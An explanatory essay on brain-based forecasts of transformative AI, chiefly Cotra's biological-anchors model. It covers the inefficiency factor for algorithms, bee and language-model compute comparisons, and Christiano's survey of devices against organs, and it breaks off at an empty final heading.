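# Correcting brain-based AI forecasts for inefficient algorithms, and the argument that a cheap route would already have been found

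## How a forecast gets from the brain to a date

Brain-based forecasting estimates when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive. A forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, works out how much a machine would need to do comparable work, and asks when somebody will be able to pay for it. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of this kind. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), the researcher Ajeya Cotra described the older versions to the podcast host Daniel Filan. Forecasters estimated the brain's computing power, followed the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as a brain cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. The dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because even with a computer powerful enough to run a brain's program, somebody would still have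 to pay to find the program.

Cotra's own forecast centres on that search. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to produce transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In concrete terms, she took this to mean the world economy growing ten times faster than today, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She wrote the report, a draft in four parts, at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds work on risks from AI.

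Two corrections strongly affect the date a brain-based forecast gives. One adjusts the estimate of the brain's computation for how much worse, or better, current algorithms are than the brain. The other lowers the probability that a small amount of computation is enough, on the grounds that if it were, somebody would already have built the system. Both come in the middle of a longer chain of estimates.

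### Units, and the difference between running and training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 1e15 and 1e18 are 3 OOM apart.

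Running a model means using a finished one, and the computation this takes is naturally measured as a rate, in FLOP/s. Training produces the model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over a great many examples, and the computation this takes is measured as a total, in FLOP. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, which cost around $1 million. Training involves running the model many times, so a model that needs a lot of computation to run also needs a lot to train.

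Comparing a model's speed with a brain's requires another unit, the subjective second, because a computer can process data much faster than a person. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second. If a language model performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does.

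### How much computation a brain performs

Cotra took her starting figure from Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2020 investigated for Open Philanthropy how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform. His main method counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the junctions at which one neuron acts on another. Carlsmith found it most plausible that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which means 1e13 to 1e15 signals arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The result is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Modelling when each neuron fires takes further computation, but there are so many fewer neurons than synapses that even a million FLOP/s per neuron stays within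 the range. He judged that learning probably fits within it too, and that the brain's other signalling mechanisms, many of them slower or less precise, would not add much.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. Cotra used 1e15 as her central value, which is roughly one operation per synapse per second.

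This is an estimate of how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed. If the only known bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to make a bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Carlsmith's cross-checks also vary widely. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up to the whole brain, imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, while an older and cruder estimate of the retina by Moravec implies 1e12 to 1e15. On balance, Carlsmith found the arguments for needing less than his range more persuasive than the arguments for needing more. Cotra told Filan that brain FLOP/s was the most important number in her model to get right, so this spread matters a good deal.

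### From the brain to a training requirement

The brain shows that some process can produce general intelligence, but it is unclear which process to count as its "training". Cotra used six hypotheses and gave each a probability.

Two of the hypotheses count biological computation directly. Under the lifetime hypothesis, training a transformative model takes about as much computation as one brain performs while growing up, adjusted upward. Under the evolution hypothesis, it takes about as much as all the nervous systems in our ancestry have performed since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm whose nervous system performs 1e4 FLOP/s, with 1e21 such animals alive at any moment over 1e16 seconds, for a total of 1e41 FLOP.

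The remaining four start from the speed of the finished model and work out how much training a model of that kind needs. The formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's running cost in FLOP per subjective second. Cotra set it at 1e16, one OOM above the brain. P is the number of parameters. She put it at 3e14, about 1.5 OOM below F, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. That is close to the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of data points the model has to learn from, with K and α estimated from past training runs. Her central value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

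H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model must act, in subjective seconds, before feedback shows whether it is doing better or worse. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback at once, while a StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. For a skill like research, the wait could be years. Cotra considered everything from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

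The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah did the arithmetic in a summary posted under Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*. A model with 3e14 parameters needs about 1e13 data points, which at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second takes 1e29 FLOP times H, the horizon length in subjective seconds. Cotra's own distributions centre on 1e30 times H, probably because she multiplied whole distributions where Shah multiplied medians. A medium horizon is halfway, in orders of magnitude, between 1,000 and a million subjective seconds, so H is about 3e4, or nine hours. Cotra's figure then gives a requirement of 3e34 FLOP.

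Three of these four hypotheses differ only in H. The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-like compute for running the model and a horizon of years, but sets P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than every possible large brain.

The central values in the table come from a 2022 guide to the model by the research organisation Epoch AI. The weights come from Part 3 of Cotra's report; some later summaries give different ones.

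| Hypothesis | What determines the training requirement | Central value (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about age 32, corrected upward | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like running cost, 7.5e8 parameters, feedback after 1 to 32 subjective years | 1e33 | 10% |
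| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the hypotheses predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the hypothesis describes the *least* computation that would work. She regarded the long-horizon case as a cautious default and thought it about 80% likely that this or an approach needing less computation would succeed. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways of giving useful feedback sooner, though perhaps not within minutes. She told Filan that the weighting was the most subjective part of the exercise and drew almost all of the criticism. When she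 gave every hypothesis equal weight, the median moved little, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed a lot.

The three rows that require the least compute hold 35% of the probability and the medium horizon another 30%, so the median of the mixture lies in the medium-horizon region. Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, puts it at 1e35 FLOP in his *Takeoff speeds report*. The distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

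### What "with 2020 algorithms" means

All of these figures are requirements with 2020 algorithms, which include what researchers in 2020 could develop with a few years of work, not only code that already existed. In discussing the genome hypothesis, Cotra asks what researchers in 2020 could design "given ~2-5 years of trying", an allowance she attributes to the definition of technical difficulty in Part 1 of her report. Davidson gives the same figure in his summary for Open Philanthropy, where experts in 2020 receive the new quantity of computation, have about two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run, and can then train the system.

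The 2020 training requirement is therefore the fewest FLOP that researchers starting from the knowledge of 2020 would have needed to train a transformative model, after two to five years of work on how to use that much computation. Cotra also assumes that they have suitable data and training environments. The requirement covers only the final training run. She estimated that whole projects in 2020, including experiments along the way, cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final run.

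Suppose the true requirement were 1e25 FLOP, and a company could buy that much compute in 2020. A capable group making a serious attempt at that scale would have built transformative AI some years later, not necessarily in 2020. If nobody made the attempt, we would see no transformative AI even if the requirement were that low.

The allowance for a few years of design work also makes the boundary of "2020 algorithms" a matter of judgement. Cotra doubted that anyone could find a genome-like architecture in that time, and gave less weight to the genome hypothesis partly for that reason. Someone more optimistic about those years would include more inventions in the allowance, and so would get a lower requirement from the same facts about machines and brains. There is no sharp test for whether an improvement belongs to the design work or to the later progress in algorithms, which the model counts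 separately.

### From a requirement to a year

Three trends turn the requirement into a date. First, algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed. Cotra assumed that this requirement halves every two to three years, up to a total reduction of 1 to 5 orders of magnitude, depending on the hypothesis. Second, the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Third, developers spend more. In Shah's summary, spending on the largest training run is $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The probability that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the probability that the requirement for that year is no greater than the computation developers can buy.

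Davidson's report puts the same comparison differently. It leaves the requirement fixed at its 2020 value and counts better algorithms as extra computation:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

A rough calculation with these inputs shows where Cotra's date comes from. AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP for $1 million is 1e17 FLOP per dollar. After two halvings of the price, that becomes 4e17 by 2025, and after ten more, about 4e20 by 2050. By then 1% of the largest economy's GDP, growing at 3% a year, would be around $500 billion, which buys 2e32 FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute required every three years, they multiply effective compute by about 1,000 between 2020 and 2050. That brings it to 2e35 FLOP, just past the median requirement of 1e35.

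The full calculation gave a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. According to Epoch AI, the model gave about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Strictly, these are the chances that somebody can afford the training run by then. Regulation or a shortage of data could delay TAI, and a cheaper route, such as several specialised systems working together, could bring it forward. Cotra guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

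By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than the model assumed. The model's structure has held up better than its date, and Davidson kept the same distribution of requirements. He added higher spending and the effect of AI on its own development, and got a median of 2043.

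### Where the two corrections enter

Forecasts based on the brain need a correction for algorithms because software changes while the brain does not. Shah points out in his summary that a forecaster in 1980 would have estimated the brain at about 1e15 FLOP/s, just as a forecaster in 2020 did. If both had assumed that a machine needs exactly as much computation as the brain, they would have given the same requirement, ignoring 40 years of improvement in algorithms. The brain figure therefore has to be multiplied by a factor that depends on the year.

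That multiplier is the inefficiency factor, which is the computation a machine needs divided by the computation the brain uses for the same result. A factor above 1 means the machine is less efficient than the brain. Some people call it a "discount factor", which is less clear because it has nothing to do with discounting future money. Algorithmic progress, a later step in the chain, is the decrease in this same factor after 2020.

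The correction for inefficient algorithms enters Cotra's model in two forms. The running factor compares the speed of a finished model with the speed of a brain. It is the increase from 1e15 to 1e16, and it affects the genome hypothesis and all three horizon hypotheses. In the horizon hypotheses, a model with a larger F also has more parameters and so needs more data. With α at 0.8, making F ten times larger therefore multiplies training computation by about 60. The training factor compares the total computation used to produce a model with the computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood, and it raises the estimate in the lifetime hypothesis. For the evolution hypothesis, Cotra left the central value at the biological estimate.

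The already-affordable update is applied next, to each hypothesis's distribution before the weights combine them. Cotra removed the probability on requirements so small that somebody could easily have paid for the training run by 2020, and gave less weight to hypotheses that had put much of their probability there, above all the lifetime hypothesis. In her report, the inefficiency factor and this update both push towards larger requirements and so towards later dates. A smaller inefficiency factor leaves more probability in the affordable range, so the update removes more.

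## The factor for running a model

Cotra's tenfold step from 1e15 for the brain to 1e16 for a transformative model is based on two guesses, one that raises the figure and one that lowers it, rather than on a measurement.

Cotra explained both guesses to Filan. She started from a "virtual human", a program that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. Such a program would be transformative, but a model could qualify as TAI even if it were somewhat less capable than a person, had gaps in its abilities, and lacked many of the skills that evolution gave our ancestors. Cotra thought these lower requirements would reduce the estimate by about one order of magnitude if machine learning designed things as well as evolution does. But human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and she judged that the model designs and training methods of 2020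 were a couple of orders of magnitude worse. The net adjustment is therefore an increase of one order of magnitude.

The penalty for worse design draws on comparisons between devices and organs, such as cameras and eyes. Cotra also compared models with animals. AlphaStar performs about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she found it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, uses somewhat more computation and seemed more sophisticated to her than a bee. These comparisons suggest a running factor near 1, not 100, but they are hard to take at face value because playing StarCraft and finding nectar can't be measured on a common scale.

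Cotra also used comparisons with animals to limit the possible error in her estimate. If training a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude more computation than she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly, whose brain is 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should have matched primates or large birds. Neither seemed right to her. This check rules out errors that large, but it would not detect an error of two or three orders of magnitude.

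The spread around 1e16 is wide. According to Shah's summary, Cotra added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation to allow for the step from brain to machine, on top of her uncertainty about the brain itself. Even if the total standard deviation were only two orders of magnitude, there would be about a one in three chance that the true figure lies outside the range from 1e14 to 1e18. The tenfold shift in the central estimate is small compared with this spread.

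### Why the factor counts almost twice in training

The running factor compounds in training because computation and parameters grow together. In a simple neural network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass (each time the network processes an input), so doubling the computation per pass means doubling the parameters. Other designs do more computation per parameter, but the ratio stays roughly constant as they grow. Cotra put this ratio at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass.

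She also needed the number of passes per second, and thought 0.1 to 10 would be enough to match human speed. Synapses, which are loosely comparable to parameters, each fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1, so a model that handles one piece of text per pass would need a few passes a second. Matching human reaction times would take slightly more, 4 to 10 passes a second, because most people react in about 250 milliseconds and fighter pilots in nearer 100.

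Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30, towards the higher end, because she expected researchers to prefer designs with fewer parameters, which need less data. This ratio gives her figure of 3e14 parameters.

With this ratio, P equals F/30, and the training formula becomes:

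training FLOP = F × H × K × (F/30)^0.8

Training computation is thus proportional to F^1.8. A tenfold rise in F multiplies it by 63, because each subjective second takes ten times as much computation and training requires 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as much data. An error of two orders of magnitude in F becomes an error of 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,000, in the training requirement. If data needs grew in direct proportion to parameters, as much learning theory suggests, a tenfold rise in F would multiply training computation by 100.

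Around 2050 in Cotra's forecast, cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic growth multiply effective compute by about 1.7 each year. At that rate, a 63-fold increase in the requirement delays the date by roughly seven or eight years. In the 2030s, when spending is still doubling every two years, the delay is about five years. The median of Cotra's whole mixture moves less, because the lifetime and evolution hypotheses do not use F. The genome hypothesis does, but it fixes the number of parameters, so a tenfold rise in F raises its training compute only tenfold.

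The ratio of computation to parameters is an observed regularity that designers can depart from. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did a great deal of computation with relatively few learned parameters. A "mixture of experts" model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each input, so it can have many more parameters without needing much more computation to run. GShard, a 2020 model that Cotra mentions as an exception, uses this design, as do many large open models released since. For such models, the computation needed to run them is a poor guide to the number of parameters.

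### Moravec's estimate from the retina

A forecaster can try to measure the running factor, rather than judge it, by finding a task that both nervous tissue and a program perform. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

The retina begins processing an image before sending signals to the brain. About 100 million neurons feed a million output fibres, and each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec assumed the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections, repeated ten times a second, take 1e9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec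 multiplied by that ratio and got 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. At the rate computers were improving, he expected machines this powerful to be cheap in the 2020s.

An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision. More importantly, Moravec's figure already includes the efficiency of the programs he used, because he counted the instructions that real programs needed. Multiplying his figure by an inefficiency factor would correct for the algorithms twice. Carlsmith's count of signals does not include how much computation a machine would need for the same work. Comparing Moravec's 1e14 with Carlsmith's 1e15 suggests that the vision programs of the 1990s had a running factor of about 0.1.

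Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3e12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were closely matched. This is weak support, since there is no independent evidence for the one thirtieth. The same comparison gives a very different answer for arithmetic. Moravec put human calculating ability at less than one instruction per second, so even a very simple computer is far more efficient at arithmetic than a brain, which evolution never selected for that task. Comparing a brain and a computer on one task is therefore poor evidence about the general running factor unless both are reasonably well suited to the task.

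The retina is a better case than arithmetic, but scaling up from it is difficult. The 100 instructions cover only edges and movement, and artificial networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need far more computation. The estimate also depends on the multiplier. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but, on Moravec's own figures, only 1,000 times as many neurons. Scaling by neurons would give 1e12 instructions per second instead of 1e14.

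In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith gave retina-based estimates less weight for reasons like these. He was unsure how much computation it would take to reproduce everything the retina does, and how similar the retina is to the rest of the brain. Moravec's figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. It assumes very efficient programs that imitate the combined behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons.

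### Bees and image classifiers

In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested Cotra's claim that computer vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Shor compared them on few-shot image classification, where the learner sees only a few labelled examples of each category before sorting new images. With four categories and one example of each, the task is called four-way, one-shot classification. Shor chose few-shot classification mainly because researchers had already studied it in both bees and machines, though learning a new task from a few examples also seems relevant to transformative work.

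The data on bees came from an experiment that Zhang, Srinivasan and two colleagues published in 2004. Each bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture. It then flew into a second chamber, from which it could see four pictures on the far wall of a third: a star-shaped flower, a circular flower, a plant stem and a landscape. A tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. Over three days of training, in which each bee made about 80 rewarded visits, the bees learned to pick the picture identical to the sample. The experimenters then tested them with new pictures, so that the bee had to pick one of the same kind as the sample. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

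The bees also scored about 60% when the correct picture was identical to the sample. Shor concluded that poor eyesight probably limited them more than any weakness in learning. Shor estimated from the layout of the maze that the bees saw each picture at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

For the machine, Shor used a model that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It scored 72.8% on five-way, one-shot classification of photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Choosing among five categories is harder than choosing among four, so Shor converted the bees' score by treating a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, all with the same error rate. This makes 60% on a four-way task equivalent to about 55% on a five-way task. The model was more accurate, though the bees' pictures were probably harder to tell apart, since the two kinds of flower looked very similar.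 Other models scored up to about 90% on the photographs, but Shor chose the least accurate one listed because its score was closest to the bees'.

Shor then estimated how much computation each side used per image. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Using Carlsmith's values for human neurons, Shor estimated 3e9 FLOP/s for signals at synapses and 1e10 FLOP/s for determining when neurons fire. The mushroom bodies, the parts of the brain most involved in vision and learning, make up about a third of it, which leaves roughly 4e9 FLOP/s for the task. At five seconds per image, that comes to 2e10 FLOP.

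The estimate for the model starts from ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network that uses about 5e8 FLOP on an image of 112 by 112 pixels. Lee's model has 12 layers and takes smaller images, so Shor scaled that figure down in proportion and got 2e7 FLOP. On these figures, the bee used 1,000 times as much computation as the model and was less accurate.

If the same ratio held for people, a transformative model would need 1,000 times less computation than the human brain. Applied to Carlsmith's range for the brain, this gives 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The middle of this range, 1e12, is four orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate. When Shor entered the new figure in Cotra's model, changing nothing else, the median date for TAI moved from around 2050 to around 2035. Shor advised a much smaller change, to about 2045, because the comparison was so uncertain. Shor also took the result as some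 support for brain-based forecasting, because the gap was not much larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates. A far larger gap would have made the approach suspect.

Several of the inputs are weak. Shor chose the five-second figure "somewhat arbitrarily" after working out that each visit to the maze took less than 30 seconds. If a bee needs only half a second to recognise a picture, the estimate of its computation falls by a factor of ten. Shor was also unsure whether values for human neurons apply to bees.

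The estimate for the model has a more serious problem, because it was made by scaling down ResNet-18. Lee's network has fewer but wider layers, and it processes the image at full resolution for longer. Shor acknowledged that calculating the FLOP from the network's published design would be more accurate. The published calculation also contains a small slip, dividing by 122 instead of the image width, 112. Correcting it raises the estimate from 2.3e7 to 2.7e7 FLOP and lowers the gap to about 700.

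The network has four blocks, each with three main layers, and the layers in successive blocks have 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters. The image's width and height halve after each block. Running the network on a 32 by 32 pixel image takes about 5e8 multiplications and as many additions, or 1e9 FLOP in total. The bee's 2e10 FLOP is about 20 times that, not 1,000 times.

Shah liked the study but thought it was biased in the model's favour even with the original numbers. A model trained for one task should be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many things. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, while the model only needs features that help it classify images. Shah suspected that bees would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of image, such as stylised drawings. Another commenter remembered bees as poor at abstract shapes, but Shor pointed to experiments in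 which they classified such shapes well. Finally, Shah objected that a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time, because sometimes it wants to do something else.

Some of the model's advantage could carry over to transformative AI, which would not need every human ability either. Shah accepted this, but expected transformative tasks to need a fairly broad understanding of the world. He guessed that the comparison should be adjusted by a factor of about 50, which would mean a transformative model needs one-twentieth as much computation as the human brain. He thought this would bring the median date forward to about 2045.

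Shah applied his adjustment to a gap of 1,000. If the gap is about 20, the same adjustment implies that the machine needs two or three times as much computation as the brain. That is much closer to Cotra's factor of ten, and well within her uncertainty. The bee study is therefore poor evidence for a running factor far below 1.

Shor had tried to allow for the bee's other abilities by borrowing Carlsmith's assumption that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. Even at 0.3%, Shor found the model about ten times as efficient as the bee. With the corrected compute figure of 1e9 FLOP, the bee is more efficient at 0.3%.

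### The running cost of a recent language model

Language models allow a more direct comparison with people, because both can read text and solve written problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes enough detail about its models for others to calculate how much computation they take to run. The May 2025 version of its reasoning model, R1, has 671 billion parameters, but because it is a mixture of experts, it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (about three quarters of a word).

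R1 does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so each token takes 2 × 3.7e10, or 7.4e10 FLOP. A person reading four words a second gets through about five tokens a second. At that speed, R1 performs 3.7e11 FLOP/s, about 2,700 times less than the central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. Even at 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain would use 27 times as much as R1. A model of this design would need 1e14 active parameters to reach 1e15 FLOP/s at reading speed.

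Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so reading speed is not always the right basis for comparison. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. According to DeepSeek, R1 solved 87.5% of the 2025 problems and used about 23,000 tokens on each. That takes 1.7e15 FLOP per problem. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 7.2e17 FLOP in 12 minutes, about 400 times as much.

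This still understates R1's computation, because a language model also has to compare each new token with the text before it. With answers this long, that could double or quadruple the total. R1 would then use 100 to 200 times less computation than the brain, instead of 400 times less. Repeated attempts would narrow the gap further. Leaving aside the extra computation for long texts, R1 can produce about 13,500 tokens for every second a person spends on a task before it uses more computation than the person's brain.

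These figures suggest a running factor far below 1 for some kinds of intellectual work. They do not show that Cotra's 1e16 was too high for a transformative model, because R1 is not transformative. R1 also benefits from five years of algorithmic progress, while her estimate was for the algorithms of 2020. The comparison also ignores many things the brain does.

The most obvious difference is the brain's range of abilities. While someone solves a maths problem, much of the brain is busy with sight, hearing, balance and other functions. If only a tenth of the brain's computation goes towards the problem, the gap shrinks from a factor of 400 to 40. Some adjustment is also due in the other direction, because R1 covers far more subjects and languages than any one person knows. But this breadth adds little to the computation needed to run it, since most of its parameters aren't used for any given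 token. It does take up memory, which a count of FLOP/s ignores. Carlsmith warns that a computer with enough FLOP/s to match the brain would also need enough memory and fast enough data transfer.

A person also keeps learning while working. R1's parameters stay fixed after training, and it can use new information only while that information is in the text it is processing. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain has to cover learning, because brains learn new tasks. Several of the experts he consulted thought learning might roughly double the computation needed. If so, adding continual learning to a model need not add much to the FLOP/s it requires. The harder problem is finding a method that lets a model absorb new information without losing what it learned before.

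Controlling a body could make a much larger difference, because it requires a constant stream of visual information. Models that accept images commonly convert each one into several hundred tokens. If a model used as much computation per token as R1 and processed ten images a second (the rate Moravec gave for the retina) at 500 tokens each, it would perform about 3.7e14 FLOP/s. That is within a factor of three of the central estimate for the brain. A smaller network built for vision could process the images with much less computation, but it would not apply the larger model's full abilities to every image.

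## Comparing engineered devices with living organs

Cotra's view that human designs are a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than natural ones draws on a short survey by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised her on the report. Christiano looked at problems that engineers and evolution have both tried to solve, such as pumping blood, capturing sunlight and detecting light, and estimated how much the solutions differ in efficiency. Cotra used his results for both forms of the inefficiency factor. She likened a brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organ uses while it works, and the computation of a childhood to the energy it takes to build the organ.

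The table gives Christiano's estimates in orders of magnitude. "3 worse" means that the device does about 1,000 times worse than its living counterpart.

| Device and living counterpart | Stage | Measure | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidney | In use | Energy | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart, heart | In use | Energy | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel, leaf | In use | Efficiency at converting sunlight | 1 better |
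| V100 computer chip, brain | In use | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 worse |
| Light sensor, eye | In use | Overall performance for a given power | 3 to 4 worse |
| Locomotion | In use | Energy | 2 worse |
| Solar panel, leaf | Construction | Time to repay the energy of building it | 4 worse |
| Chemical fuel plant, liver | Construction | Time to repay the energy of building it | 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip, brain | Construction | Energy | 4 worse |

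Christiano concluded that devices are typically 2 to 3 OOM less efficient than organs in the energy or mass they need for a given performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further 2 to 4 OOM. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent. In a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Cotra puts the gap at about 1 to 3 OOM for energy consumption and 3 to 5 OOM for manufacturing. Her energy range fits the table slightly better than Christiano's 2 to 3 OOM. Her manufacturing range is hard to compare with his because "further" is ambiguous. If he meant that the manufacturing gap adds to the gap in use, the total is 4 to 7 OOM and her range is on the low side.

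### Two of the comparisons in detail

A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kW and runs for about ten hours a week, an average of 170 W. The whole human body uses about 80 W. Christiano assumed that the kidneys' share of this power matches their share of body weight, around 0.5%, and so estimated that they use about 0.5 W. By that estimate, the machine uses 340 times as much energy as the kidneys, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more, rounded up to 3 in the table.

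The figure for the kidneys is too low. They account for roughly 8% of the body's resting energy use, or 6 W, which cuts the ratio to below 30. But a standard dialysis schedule clears perhaps 10 to 15% as much waste as healthy kidneys, and allowing for this brings the ratio back to about 200. Christiano's estimate is still about right, but only because two errors of roughly an order of magnitude cancel.

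For manufacturing, Christiano started from prices. A $15,000 machine can serve 15 patients, so each patient's share is $1,000. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), that would buy 20,000 kWh, while growing a 150-gram kidney takes about 0.2 kWh, a gap of five orders of magnitude. He reduced the gap to four because a substantial part of the machine's price pays for patents and licences. The same problem affects all of his manufacturing figures, since converting a price into energy treats wages and profits as if they were spent on energy. He thought this might overstate evolution's advantage by up to an order of magnitude.

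The other case compares the brain with a V100, a chip Nvidia released in 2017 that many laboratories used to train models. Christiano put the chip at 5e13 FLOP/s on 300 W and the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 W, so the brain does 300 times as much computation per watt. He thought this overstated the difference about tenfold, because the chip moves more data per operation and works at higher precision than a brain probably needs, and because 1e15 was at the top of his range for the brain. That leaves a gap of one to two orders of magnitude.

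Matching 1e15 FLOP/s takes 20 of these chips, which cost perhaps $60,000, or 1.2 million kWh at Christiano's conversion rate. A brain's tissue contains about 2 kWh, nearly 6 orders of magnitude less. Christiano reduced the difference to 5 orders of magnitude in his notes, and the figure in the table is 4.

### How far the survey supports the two factors

The six rows for devices in use average 1.75 OOM worse, using the midpoint of each range. That is close to the penalty of about 2 OOM that Cotra applied before she lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative. But the average is imprecise, because there are only six rows and they run from ten times better to 10,000 times worse. Some of the estimates are also poorly supported. For locomotion, the notes contain no calculation, only a list of things to look at, such as a 20 kg robot arm that lifts 5 kg and a 4 kg human arm that lifts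 20 kg. For light sensors, the estimate depends on how one combines power, speed and precision. Multiplying the shortfalls puts most cameras 6 OOM behind the eye and the best-balanced one 4 to 5 OOM behind. Christiano settled on about 3 OOM, because the published figures for the eye describe its best performance on each measure separately.

He also chose the examples by hand, and said he would like a more representative sample. The list is biased in both directions. It leaves out the worst devices, because a heart or kidney substitute 100 times less efficient than the original would often be useless to a patient, so nobody builds one. But it also favours biology, because every comparison starts from something that evolution has optimised for a very long time. A survey that started from things engineers do well, such as sending messages across an ocean or multiplying large numbers, would make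 biology look far worse.

Whether solar panels outperform plants depends on the measure. Panels convert about 1 OOM more of the sunlight that falls on them than leaves do. But a panel costing $1 per watt has to run for 20,000 hours to generate energy worth its price, which takes about 4,000 days at five hours of strong sun a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, which is about 4 OOM faster. Neither measure obviously corresponds to FLOP.

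Manufacturing costs, such as the price of a dialysis machine, are harder to defend as a basis for the training factor, because they have no bearing on how much data a model needs to learn. The 2 kWh in a brain's tissue goes into fats and proteins and has nothing to do with learning. A brain learns by running, and at 20 W for 32 years it uses about 5,600 kWh. The resources needed to train a model are more like this much larger figure, which is power multiplied by time. The training factor could be larger than the running factor if a model has poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs more examples than a person to learn the same thing. Byrnes points out that the two factors would be equal if the model learned from equally little data.

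### The double-counting objection

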